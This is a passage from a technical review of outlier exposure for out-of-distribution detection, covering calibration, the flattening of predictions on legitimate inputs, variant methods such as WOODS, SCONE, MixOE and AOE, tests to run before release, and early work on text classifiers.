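The classifier in the example scores 10%. One with zero confidence on its mistakes and full confidence elsewhere would score 100%.

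| Labelled data | RMS error, temperature only | RMS error, OE and temperature | RMS error, OE, temperature and rescaling | Soft F1, temperature only | Soft F1, OE and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 52.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 52.8% | 65.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 62.9% | 72.2% |

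Outlier exposure improved every figure. The rescaling in the fourth column removes the floor of 1/K by replacing each confidence p with (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K). With ten classes, this turns 10% into zero and 55% into 50%. With 100 or 200 classes, it makes almost no difference because the floor is 1% or lower. On CIFAR-10 without outlier exposure, rescaling lowered the figure only slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%, because an ordinary classifier's confidence on outliers is far above the floor.

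The results do not fit the appendix's description of the mixture as half familiar images and half outliers. With ten classes, the classifier has at least 10% confidence on every outlier and is always wrong, so outliers that make up half of the test add at least 5 points to the MAD error. The MAD error for house numbers was 2.4%. Underconfidence on familiar images could cancel part of the outliers' error if both groups fell in the same bins, but this classifier separated them almost perfectly. The paper's detection tests used one outlier for every five familiar images. That ratio would add at least 1.7 points, which fits the reported error much better.

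### How the result depends on the share of outliers

An invented example shows why the ratio of familiar inputs to outliers matters. Two ten-class classifiers are both right on 95% of familiar inputs. The ordinary one has 95% confidence on familiar inputs and 70% on outliers, while the one trained with outlier exposure has 90% on familiar inputs and 20% on outliers. If familiar inputs and outliers fall in separate bins, the calibration error is the average of the two groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how common each group is. The last column applies a temperature of about 0.85 to the second classifier, which raises its confidence to 95% on familiar inputs and 22% on outliers.

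| Share of outliers | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 6 | 11.7% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 35.0% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

Before the temperature step, outlier exposure gives lower calibration error only if more than about one input in eleven is an outlier. A system that receives one outlier per thousand inputs would be better calibrated without outlier exposure. A test with many outliers can't show this, because most of the average error comes from the outliers.

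Testing on a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers can also hide calibration errors in opposite directions. A classifier might give 80% confidence to every input, but label 95% of familiar inputs correctly and no outliers correctly. On a test with 19 outliers per 100 familiar inputs, it would show almost no calibration error, because 95 of every 119 labels, or about 80%, would be right.

### Calibration on familiar data alone

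In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) report calibration on in-distribution test images after outlier exposure. They trained single networks and ensembles of five, averaging the predictions within each ensemble. ImageNet-200 is the 200-class subset of ImageNet in the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Labelled data | Accuracy, one OE network | Calibration error, one OE network | Calibration error, five OE networks | Calibration error, five ordinary networks |
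|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 77.6% | 37.3% | 36.7% | – |

Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy limits how much of it can be overconfidence. A network that is right 77.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 22.4 points on average, even if it assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. At least 15 of the 37 points of error on ImageNet-200 must therefore be underconfidence. If all 37 are, the average confidence was only about 40%. The same argument suggests some underconfidence on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 5.4 points and the error was 5.9. The CIFAR-100 figures are consistent with either overconfidence or underconfidence.

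The choice of outliers probably explains why the error on ImageNet-200 is so large. The OpenOOD protocol takes them from the other 800 ImageNet classes, so many look much like the labelled photographs. When a network cannot tell the two groups apart, the loss also pulls its predictions on images from the 200 labelled classes towards uniform.

The last column of the table may make outlier exposure look worse than it is. Dereka and colleagues fitted a temperature before computing the figures for ordinary ensembles, but do not say whether they did so for the networks trained with outliers. They probably did not, because a single temperature can correct a general lack of confidence, and an error of 37 points would be hard to explain after such a fit.

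Other results show little or no harm. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) found that average confidence on in-distribution test sets was about the same with outlier exposure as with Bayesian networks and ordinary ensembles. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) trains without a uniform target, using outliers generated from the network's own features. This lowered in-distribution calibration error from 0.6% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 3.2% to 4.0% on CIFAR-100. Cheon and Paik's noise warm-up, which uses no outliers once training on real images begins, lowered calibration error throughout.

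### Controlling confidence during training

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a term to the loss that ties confidence on familiar data to accuracy. They first train a network in the ordinary way and record its training accuracy A. They then fine-tune it with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda_1\bigl(A-\bar{c}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl|\frac{1}{K}-p_k(x')\Bigr|$$

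where c̄ is the average confidence on labelled training images and x′ runs over the outliers. The last term has the same target as ordinary outlier exposure but measures the distance from it differently. An earlier version penalised only the largest probability, which caused trouble. With three classes, pushing down the top one raised another, which then became the top one and needed pushing down in turn.

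On CIFAR-100, at a threshold that caught 95% of outliers, the method wrongly flagged 28.9% of familiar images, compared with 38.5% for outlier exposure. The confidence term also recovered part of the accuracy lost by adding the outlier term.

The evidence on calibration is more limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 1,000 film reviews. On both, it had lower calibration error than an ordinary network and a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin. They did not compare its calibration with that of plain outlier exposure, so the experiment does not show how much the confidence term contributes.

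The term controls only average confidence. If a network gives half of its images 100% confidence and the other half 50%, and is right on 75% of each half, its average confidence matches its accuracy but its calibration error is 25%. Also, the target is training accuracy, which usually exceeds accuracy on new data. If a network is right on 99% of its training images and 75% of its test images, the term pushes its average confidence on the training images toward 99%. This counteracts underconfidence caused by the outliers but doesn't correct ordinary overconfidence.

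In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) change the outlier target instead. They argue that a uniform target "over-softens" predictions by erasing real similarities, such as a school bus's resemblance to a truck. Their target is the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature that the network learns during training. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives a school bus logits of 0, 0 and 3, which makes the probability of "truck" 91%. At a temperature of 4.5, the target for "truck" is 49%, compared with 33% for a uniform target.

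This lowered FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted, by 0.6 to 9.1 points compared with outlier exposure, and slightly raised accuracy on familiar images. Wan and colleagues did not measure calibration. A school bus has no correct label here, so a prediction of 49% is less well calibrated than one of 33%. The difference may shrink over training, though, because at any temperature above one the target is flatter than the current prediction. A network that kept following it would still reach equal probabilities, only more slowly.

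### Calibration under covariate shift

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on shifted inputs, so some loss of confidence can improve their calibration. But outlier exposure can also lower accuracy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration under shift using outliers only after training. The team trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, ranging from everyday photographs to mammograms. When fitting the temperature, they added photographs of textures with uniform labels, about one for every ten labelled images. Temperature is a single number applied to every input, so the outliers can only raise or lower confidence everywhere, and the predicted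 labels stay the same.

Training with the textures improved calibration on images from other scanners, hospitals or regions in all eight tasks, but it increased calibration error on in-distribution images, sometimes substantially. Textures have nothing to do with mammograms, so the benefit probably comes from a general reduction in confidence rather than from information about the shift. Evidence for this explanation is that combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two common penalties on confidence during training, calibrated classifiers about as well under shift without any outliers.

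For ensembles, by contrast, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift, and worsened it even more on in-distribution images. Averaging several networks already lowers confidence, so lowering it further can easily make the ensemble underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend fitting each member's temperature on labelled data alone before averaging.

### Temperature scaling after outlier exposure

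Fitting a temperature on familiar images should correct general underconfidence after outlier exposure. The fitted temperature is then below one, which sharpens predictions on outliers too. Exactly uniform predictions don't change, because dividing equal logits by the same number leaves them equal. In the two-classifier example, confidence on an outlier rises only from 20% to 22%. But if the model still has 60% confidence on an outlier after training, that confidence rises to 70%.

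The more underconfident the network is, the more correcting it by temperature scaling raises its confidence on outliers. If a 200-class network averages 40% confidence at 78% accuracy, roughly as on ImageNet-200, the temperature that corrects its confidence on a typical familiar image would raise its confidence on an outlier from 20% to about 49%.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration only after the temperature step, so their figures include this drawback, and the benefit on outliers clearly outweighed it. They report results only for the mixture of familiar images and outliers, so we can't tell how much calibration improved on familiar images or how much confidence rose on missed outliers. The temperature step should barely affect detection, as with ordinary networks. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also found at most a mild effect, though the eight methods they tested did not include outlier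 exposure.

Sharpening is riskier under covariate shift. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one collection and applied them to X-rays from another. The classifiers had no outlier training, but the fitted temperatures were below one, as for an underconfident network. Calibration error on the new X-rays changed little and in no consistent direction, while confidence on wrong diagnoses rose systematically. Anyone who sharpens a network after outlier exposure should therefore measure its confidence on errors separately, because that confidence can rise while average calibration error stays the same.

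## When legitimate predictions are flattened

Flattening occurs when training toward the uniform target makes a model lose justified confidence on legitimate inputs. Random points cause it when inputs have few dimensions, because many of them land among the training data. With real outliers, flattening has several other causes, which need different remedies.

The ideal predictor derived earlier outputs r(x)p(y|x) + (1 − r(x))/K, where r(x) is the probability that an input at x is in-distribution. While r(x) is above zero, the correct class still has the highest probability, so the classifier loses confidence but not accuracy. If an input occurs only in the outlier set, r(x) is zero and every class gets the same probability, so the classifier can no longer identify the correct one.

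### Familiar inputs in the outlier set

A deployed classifier receives a steady supply of unlabelled inputs. They cost almost nothing to collect and match the conditions of use better than web photographs do, but most of them are familiar. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe such data as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

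where π is the share of genuine outliers. If this mixture serves as the outlier set, its density at a familiar input that no genuine outlier resembles is (1 − π)p_in(x), which gives

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda(1-\pi)}$$

If the penalty weight λ is 0.5 and only 10% of the outlier training set are genuine outliers, r is 0.69. A ten-class network that should be certain of its answer then minimizes its training loss by giving that answer 72% confidence. With λ = 1, this falls to 57%.

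Genuine outliers would still get 10%, so a perfect network could tell the two groups apart, but real networks separated them less well. Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on half of the labelled images and mixed the other half, without labels, into a set of web photographs. The table compares outlier exposure with their method, WOODS. The last two columns give the share of new web photographs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

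| Genuine outliers in the set | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, WOODS | OOD accepted, outlier exposure | OOD accepted, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 44% | 46% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 54% | 45% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 75.6% | 72% | 56% |
| 5% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 75% | 62% |

The classifier's accuracy was 76.0% before training with outliers. Training with a clean outlier set lowered it by one point, and training with a contaminated set lowered it by two to three. Detection declined much more, though partly because the contaminated set had fewer genuine outliers to learn from.

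WOODS replaces the weighted sum of losses with a constrained problem. It minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts, while requiring that the detector reject at most 5% of labelled inputs and that the classification loss stay within twice its original value. Suppose the mixture contains 900 familiar inputs and 100 outliers. The 5% limit lets the detector reject only about 45 of the 900, so it can improve further mainly by rejecting the 100 outliers. In practice, WOODS uses smooth approximations of these error rates, scores inputs by their energy instead of using a uniform target, and increases the penalty on a constraint whenever training violates it.

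Contamination also weakens the theoretical guarantee for WOODS. For a given amount of data, the bound on the detector's excess error is proportional to 1/π, where π is the fraction of genuine outliers, so the bound is ten times looser with 5% genuine outliers than with 50%. Shah, who included WOODS in the apple-leaf study, considers its data assumption the most realistic of those tested but notes that the mixing ratio matters.

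The 5% limit protects only inputs that resemble the labelled data. If the camera has changed since the labelled photographs were taken, WOODS can reject the new photographs and still meet both conditions.

### Classes that resemble the outliers

Outlier exposure can flatten legitimate predictions even when the outlier set contains none of the known classes. Suppose a bird classifier knows 200 species, and the outliers include another species that looks identical to one of them in some photographs. If the two species are equally common among those photographs and λ is 1, r is one half, so the ideal confidence in the known species is about 50%. That is reasonable if the classifier also encounters the other species in use, but too low if it never does.

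Such resemblance probably caused the severe underconfidence on ImageNet-200 described in the previous section.

One could avoid the problem by using only outliers that look nothing like the known classes, but then the network misses outliers that resemble them. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, built four tests from photographs of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, each with 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 held-out classes of the same kind. At a threshold that accepted 95% of images from the known classes, most methods rejected more than about 80% of photographs from the other three datasets. On three of the four datasets, however, every method rejected less than 30% of photographs from the held-out classes, and outlier exposure did not reliably beat an ordinary network.

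When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features, the training outliers surrounded the easy OOD images, while many of the held-out classes lay close to the known classes or among them. Training outliers in that same region would help the network detect the held-out classes, but giving them a uniform target would also flatten its predictions on the known classes.

Their method, MixOE, fills the region with blends. It takes a share a of a labelled image and a share 1 − a of an outlier, either by averaging the pixels or by pasting a piece of one image into the other. The target is a soft label in the same proportions:

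$$\tilde{y} = a\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-a)\,U$$

where y_in is the original label and U the uniform distribution. With 200 species and a = 0.6, the target for the correct species is 60.2%, compared with 0.5% under a uniform target. Confidence should therefore decline gradually between the known classes and the outliers.

Zhang and colleagues report that MixOE was better than or competitive with other methods at detection on all four datasets. Later results for accuracy on broader datasets are mixed. In tests by Shen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, MixOE had an accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 94.5% for outlier exposure and 94.8% for ordinary training. In tests by Wan and colleagues on CIFAR-100, MixOE had an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 76.8% for outlier exposure and 77.3% for ordinary training. MixOE may have lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 because people can often still name the object in a 60:40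 blend with complete certainty, so a 60% target trains the network to be less certain than it should be.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that lower confidence can be correct. Some benchmarks count a leopard as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a "cat" class. Low confidence on the leopard is flattening if users would want it labelled "cat", and correct detection otherwise. The researchers chose narrow classes such as bird species partly to avoid this ambiguity.

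### Rare classes

Classes with few training examples are at greater risk of flattening because r(x) depends on how common an input is. Suppose airplanes are a hundred times as common as trucks in the labelled data, and outliers resembling airplanes and outliers resembling trucks each occur at a tenth of the density of real airplanes. With ten classes and λ = 1, r is 0.91 for airplanes and 0.09 for trucks, so the ideal confidence is 92% for an airplane and 18% for a truck. "Truck" still has the highest probability for a truck, but a threshold on confidence would reject nearly every truck.

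*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this imbalance on CIFAR-10 by removing training images until the most common class had a hundred times as many as the rarest. In a plot of the features of a network trained with outlier exposure, common classes such as airplanes were separate from the outliers, but rare ones such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with them. When the training data was balanced, every class was separate from the outliers.

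The table gives their results for networks trained on balanced and imbalanced data. PASCL is their own method.

| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, imbalanced | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.9% | 72.3% | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.7% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Energy margin | 96.6% | 89.3% | 93.1% | 74.7% |
| Outlier exposure with confidence control | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 60.2% |
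| Reject class with outlier mining | 96.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| PASCL | – | 91.0% | – | 77.1% |

Outlier exposure did not lower overall accuracy on the imbalanced data. The damage shows in detection, where the network gives similar confidence to outliers and to images from rare training classes. Two variants did lower accuracy. Papadopoulos and colleagues' confidence control lowered it by 12 points compared with ordinary training, and a reject class with outlier mining lowered it by 6, although it was the best at detection.

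Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three standard remedies for class imbalance, and AUROC fell slightly each time. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 70.4%.

PASCL adds a loss term that pulls together the features of images from the same rare class and pushes them away from outliers and from other rare classes. The term excludes the common classes because they and the outliers make up most of the training data, so including them would mainly train the model to separate two groups that are already well separated. PASCL also gives classification its own final layer and normalisation statistics, because statistics computed on a mixture of labelled images and outliers do not match the familiar images the classifier will receive.

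This raised accuracy over outlier exposure by 3.8 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but raised AUROC by only about one point. Because the separate layer is meant to improve accuracy, much of the accuracy gain may come from that layer rather than from separating rare classes from outliers better.

Another approach is to give outliers different weights. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) varies the strength of the penalty with the class that each outlier resembles. With a uniform target, cutting the weight on truck-like outliers to a tenth in the truck example would raise r for trucks from 0.09 to 0.5 and their ideal confidence from 18% to 55%. The network would also be more confident on outliers that look like trucks.

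### Changed inputs with unchanged labels

Covariate shift does the most damage when the outlier set contains shifted images. For example, a noisy photograph of a dog collected during deployment may resemble nothing in the labelled data. Its r(x) is then close to zero, so training toward the uniform target removes the predicted label as well as the confidence.

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) measured this with CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Their unlabelled set was 50% noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, 40% clean ones and 10% outliers. The table shows the results with house numbers as the outliers. As before, it gives the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. SCONE is their method.

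| Method | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, noisy photographs | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 36% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.7% | 37.6% | 1% |
| Energy margin | 90.2% | 20.7% | 1% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2% |
| SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 11% |

With house numbers as the outliers, outlier exposure halved accuracy on noisy photographs. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed and detection was nearly perfect, so someone who looked only at those two usual measures would have considered it a success. When the outliers were scenes instead, accuracy on noisy photographs was 36.0%.

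The harm grew with the share of noisy photographs in the unlabelled set. WOODS's accuracy on noisy photographs was 76% when the set contained none, 74% when a tenth of the set was noisy, 66% at a fifth and 53% at a half. This is good evidence that the noisy photographs in the set caused the loss. They may not be the only cause, since outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10% in another CIFAR-10 comparison.

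WOODS requires labelled images to have an energy below zero. SCONE adds a margin by requiring their energy to be below some negative number η. Low energy requires at least one large logit, and accurate classification requires this to be the logit of the correct class. The network therefore has to place labelled images far from the boundary between classes, which leaves room for shifted versions of them to stay on the correct side.

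Bai and colleagues prove this for two classes. Assume that every shifted image lies within a distance δ of a labelled image of the same class in feature space, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. All shifted images get the correct label if every labelled image does too and has an energy below η, where

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

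With L = 0.5 and δ = 4, for example, η must be below −1.69. Each labelled image then has a logit difference of more than 2. Moving 4 units can change that difference by at most 2, so its sign stays the same. The guarantee requires a small shift in feature space, and heavy fog might cause a larger one.

The margin makes detection worse. On CIFAR-10, moving η from zero to −10 raised accuracy on noisy photographs from 53% to 85%, but raised the share of house numbers accepted from 2% to 11%. At −20, accuracy was no higher and the share accepted was 19%. With scenes as the outliers, SCONE accepted 38%, only slightly fewer than the 40% accepted by an ordinary network scored by energy. On a hundred ImageNet classes, SCONE was more accurate than WOODS on noisy photographs (65% versus 44%) but accepted more OOD images (27% versus 11%).

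SCONE also depends on having examples of the shifted inputs in its unlabelled training set. When that set contained no noisy photographs, SCONE's accuracy on them was 77%, about the same as WOODS's.

### Shared features and opposing gradients

Labelled images and outliers train the same weights, so they can interfere with each other even if no outlier resembles a familiar image as a whole. Suppose a ten-class network has an internal feature that responds to fur, and it gives the label "dog" 90% on both a labelled dog and an outlier photograph of a wolf. The gradient for the weight from "fur" to "dog" is the prediction minus the target, multiplied by the size of the feature. If the feature equals 1 on both images, the dog contributes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the wolf 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the total is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, so training lowers the weight. The network then has to recognise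 dogs by something that wolves lack, or become less confident on dogs.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify three ways in which training on outliers can interfere with classification.

The gradients from labelled images and outliers can conflict. Training on a labelled image raises only the logit of the correct class, while the uniform target for an outlier raises the logit of every class whose probability is below 1/K, even though none of those classes is correct.

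A logit from a linear layer measures how far the features lie beyond a boundary, not how typical they are of a class. For example, if two classes have a single feature x with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2 and 2, the ideal difference between their logits is 4x. This difference is 8 at the centre of the second class and 24 at x = 6, so confidence is higher at x = 6 even though points there are about 3,000 times rarer than at the centre.

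**Distribution shift.** The uniform target moves the features of outliers towards the middle of the feature space, where the network gives every class equal probability. If the middle is at x = 0, an outlier that starts at x = 6 has to pass through the second class's region to get there. While it is in that region, training pushes the network towards a uniform prediction for the outlier and a confident prediction for second-class inputs with similar features.

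Their method, ICE, replaces the last linear layer with a Gaussian model that scores each class by the distance from the image's features to the centre of that class. Training pulls labelled images towards the centre of their own class and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. Outliers therefore move away from the classes, and the loss never raises the score of a wrong class.

On CIFAR-10, ICE reached 96.4% accuracy when trained from scratch, compared with 94.9% for outlier exposure and 95.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.7%, 75.8% and 76.0%. Detection improved less consistently. AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 90.5% with outlier exposure to 90.9% with ICE, but the error rate at the 95% threshold also rose, from 31.8% to 35.0%.

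Wu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. When they added the Gaussian layer to a network trained with an energy loss, accuracy went from 94.1% to 94.0%. They then kept the ordinary layer but trained a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which removes only the contradictory gradients, and accuracy was 95.8%. This suggests that contradictory gradients are the most important of the three factors. However, separate outputs also raised accuracy slightly in Shah's apple-leaf study, where that network trained without outliers, so removing the contradictory gradients may not explain the whole gain.

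### The case for softer labels in AOE

Wan and colleagues attribute the problem to the uniform target, which they argue shrinks the differences between class scores too far. One gradient step reduces the gap between two logits by the step size times the difference between their probabilities. For the cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0, a step of size 1 reduces the gap between "cat" and "dog" from 1 to 0.58.

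On an outlier, this is what the method is meant to do, so the argument needs a reason why it would be harmful. Wan and colleagues offer a theorem about the separation Δ, defined as the average confidence on familiar inputs minus the average confidence on outliers. Let μ_in and μ_out be the average gaps between the top two logits for the two groups, and v² the variance of this gap among outliers. They derive the upper bound

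$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g(\mu_{\text{out}}) - \frac{v^2}{2}\,g'(\mu_{\text{out}}) + R, \qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

where g′ is the derivative of g and R collects the remaining terms. They interpret the variance term as a penalty for shrinking the gaps too much.

The theorem does not establish this. With ten classes, lowering μ_out from 2 to 0 reduces g from 0.45 to 0.10, which raises the bound. If every outlier gets exactly uniform predictions, v² is zero and the variance term disappears. Apart from R, the bound is then as high as it can be for a given μ_in. An upper bound also cannot show that the actual separation is smaller. Uniform labels could still do harm by lowering μ_in, as in the wolf example, but the theorem treats μ_in as fixed.

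The proof also assumes that the network classifies most familiar inputs well and that μ_out is at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. It replaces a second derivative with the larger first derivative and assigns the difference to R, without showing that R is small. With ten classes and μ_out = 0, the second derivative is 0.072 and the first is 0.090.

The appendix gives a second argument that a softened prediction is closer than a uniform one to the outlier's true relationship with the known classes. But the argument defines that relationship as the network's own prediction plus a little noise. If the network wrongly gives a school bus a 91% probability of being a truck, the proof treats roughly 91% as correct.

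AOE's target is the network's own prediction, softened by a learned temperature. Wan and colleagues limit the temperature to between 1 and 10, and in their runs it settled between 1.5 and 2 before declining near the end. At a temperature of 2, the target for the school bus is a 69% probability of "truck". In the version that trains the temperature and the network together, the loss also pushes the softened prediction towards uniform.

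The table gives the measured share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The alternating version updates the temperature and the network in turn.

| Labelled data | OOD images | Outlier exposure | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8% | 17.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
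| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8% | 46.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.2% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

For each row, the abstract quotes the improvement from the better of the two versions. The largest improvement, for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100, comes mostly from images of house numbers, where joint training cut the share accepted from 52% to 25%. On the other three far-OOD test sets, the gain was between 1.6 and 3.8 points. With WideResNet, a different network design, the average far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 was only 1.3 points.

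Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. These lowered the far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's gain, though results varied by several points between runs. Preserving resemblances between classes may therefore explain only part of AOE's improvement. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE has less advantage when the outliers are unlike all the known classes, because its targets are then almost uniform.

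### Why standard tests show little loss of accuracy

Lee et al., Hendrycks et al., and Hein et al. all found little or no loss of accuracy on standard image datasets. Later comparisons mostly show the same result, including some in papers meant to correct such a loss.

| Comparison | Labelled data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
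| Wu and colleagues, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, from scratch | CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 85.8% |

The losses are at most about half a percentage point. Shen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison is unfair because they fine-tuned only the networks that used outliers, which scored 75.9%, compared with 68.7% for the networks that did not.

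These datasets avoid most causes of flattening. The classes are equally common, the test images come from the same source as the training images, and researchers usually remove known classes from the outlier set. With hundreds or thousands of examples per class, a large network can also learn features that separate familiar images from outliers. During fine-tuning, a low learning rate limits how far the weights can move from those of an accurate classifier.

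Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of flattening, because a network's confidence in a correct label can fall from 95% to 30% without any loss of accuracy. The ImageNet-200 results fit this pattern. One set of experiments showed severe underconfidence, while Wan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Harder outliers seem to carry a greater risk. In Wan and colleagues' tests, DOE, a 2023 method that transforms outliers to make them difficult for the current network, had an accuracy of 79.9% on ImageNet-200. This was 6.5 points below ordinary training, and results varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100, DOE lost only 1.6 points.

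### Tests before release

Since overall accuracy can hide flattening, engineers need to break the results down and compare them with those of a network trained without outliers:

1. Train the same network with λ = 0 and with several values up to and beyond the planned one, such as 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, using more than one random seed.
2. For each class, record the accuracy, the average confidence, and the share of inputs that the detector rejects at the planned threshold.
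3. Repeat this for shifted inputs whose labels are known, such as foggy or noisy photographs, at several strengths.
4. Plot each measure against λ.

Where confidence or accuracy falls helps identify the cause. If confidence falls by a similar amount in every class, the outlier set may contain familiar inputs, or λ may be too high. If it falls in only a few classes, outliers that resemble those classes are a likely cause. Running the λ = 0 network on the outlier set and inspecting the images it most confidently assigns to those classes can help find them. If accuracy falls only on shifted inputs, a useful check is whether the outlier set contains similar shifts.

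A network's confidence on shifted inputs should be compared with its accuracy on the same inputs, not just with the confidence of the λ = 0 network, which is often overconfident on them.

The rejection rate also needs to be measured for each class, because a threshold set on the overall rate can reject most or all of a rare class. If trucks make up 2% of familiar inputs, a detector that rejects only 5% of familiar inputs could still reject every truck.

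Rare classes often have too few test images for this check. With 50 test images of trucks and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is almost 6 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 400 images, the standard error falls to 2 points.

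## Uniform targets in language models and reward models

Outlier exposure works the same way for a text classifier with a fixed list of labels as for an image classifier. It is harder to apply to a language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

### Text classifiers and small language models

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested three text classifiers, all small recurrent networks fine-tuned with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. One sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, one sorted questions into 50 types, and one labelled film reviews as positive or negative. FPR90 here is the share of familiar texts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of OOD texts.

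| Labelled data | FPR90 before | FPR90 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The gains were as large as those for images. Using books from Project Gutenberg instead of Wikipedia made little difference for film reviews, where the AUROC was 90.1%.

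The film-review result is harder to interpret than the other two because the OOD texts for that classifier included reviews of restaurants, products and other films, which can still be correctly labelled "positive" or "negative". The table counts lower confidence on these reviews as better detection, but a user who wanted them labelled would consider it an unwanted loss of confidence.

The outliers also had to resemble the task's own text. If the labelled texts are all in lowercase and the Wikipedia sentences contain capitals, the network can recognise every outlier by its capitals. The same kind of shortcut made noisy photographs fail as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that preprocessing the outliers to be closer to the labelled data improved detection significantly.

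Hendrycks et al. also trained two small language models on newspaper text, one to predict the next word and the other the next character, and used Wikipedia text as the outliers. Each prediction is a classification with one class per token, so they added the penalty for non-uniform predictions at every position in the Wikipedia text. For the character model, they put the outliers in lowercase and removed characters that did not occur in the newspaper text.

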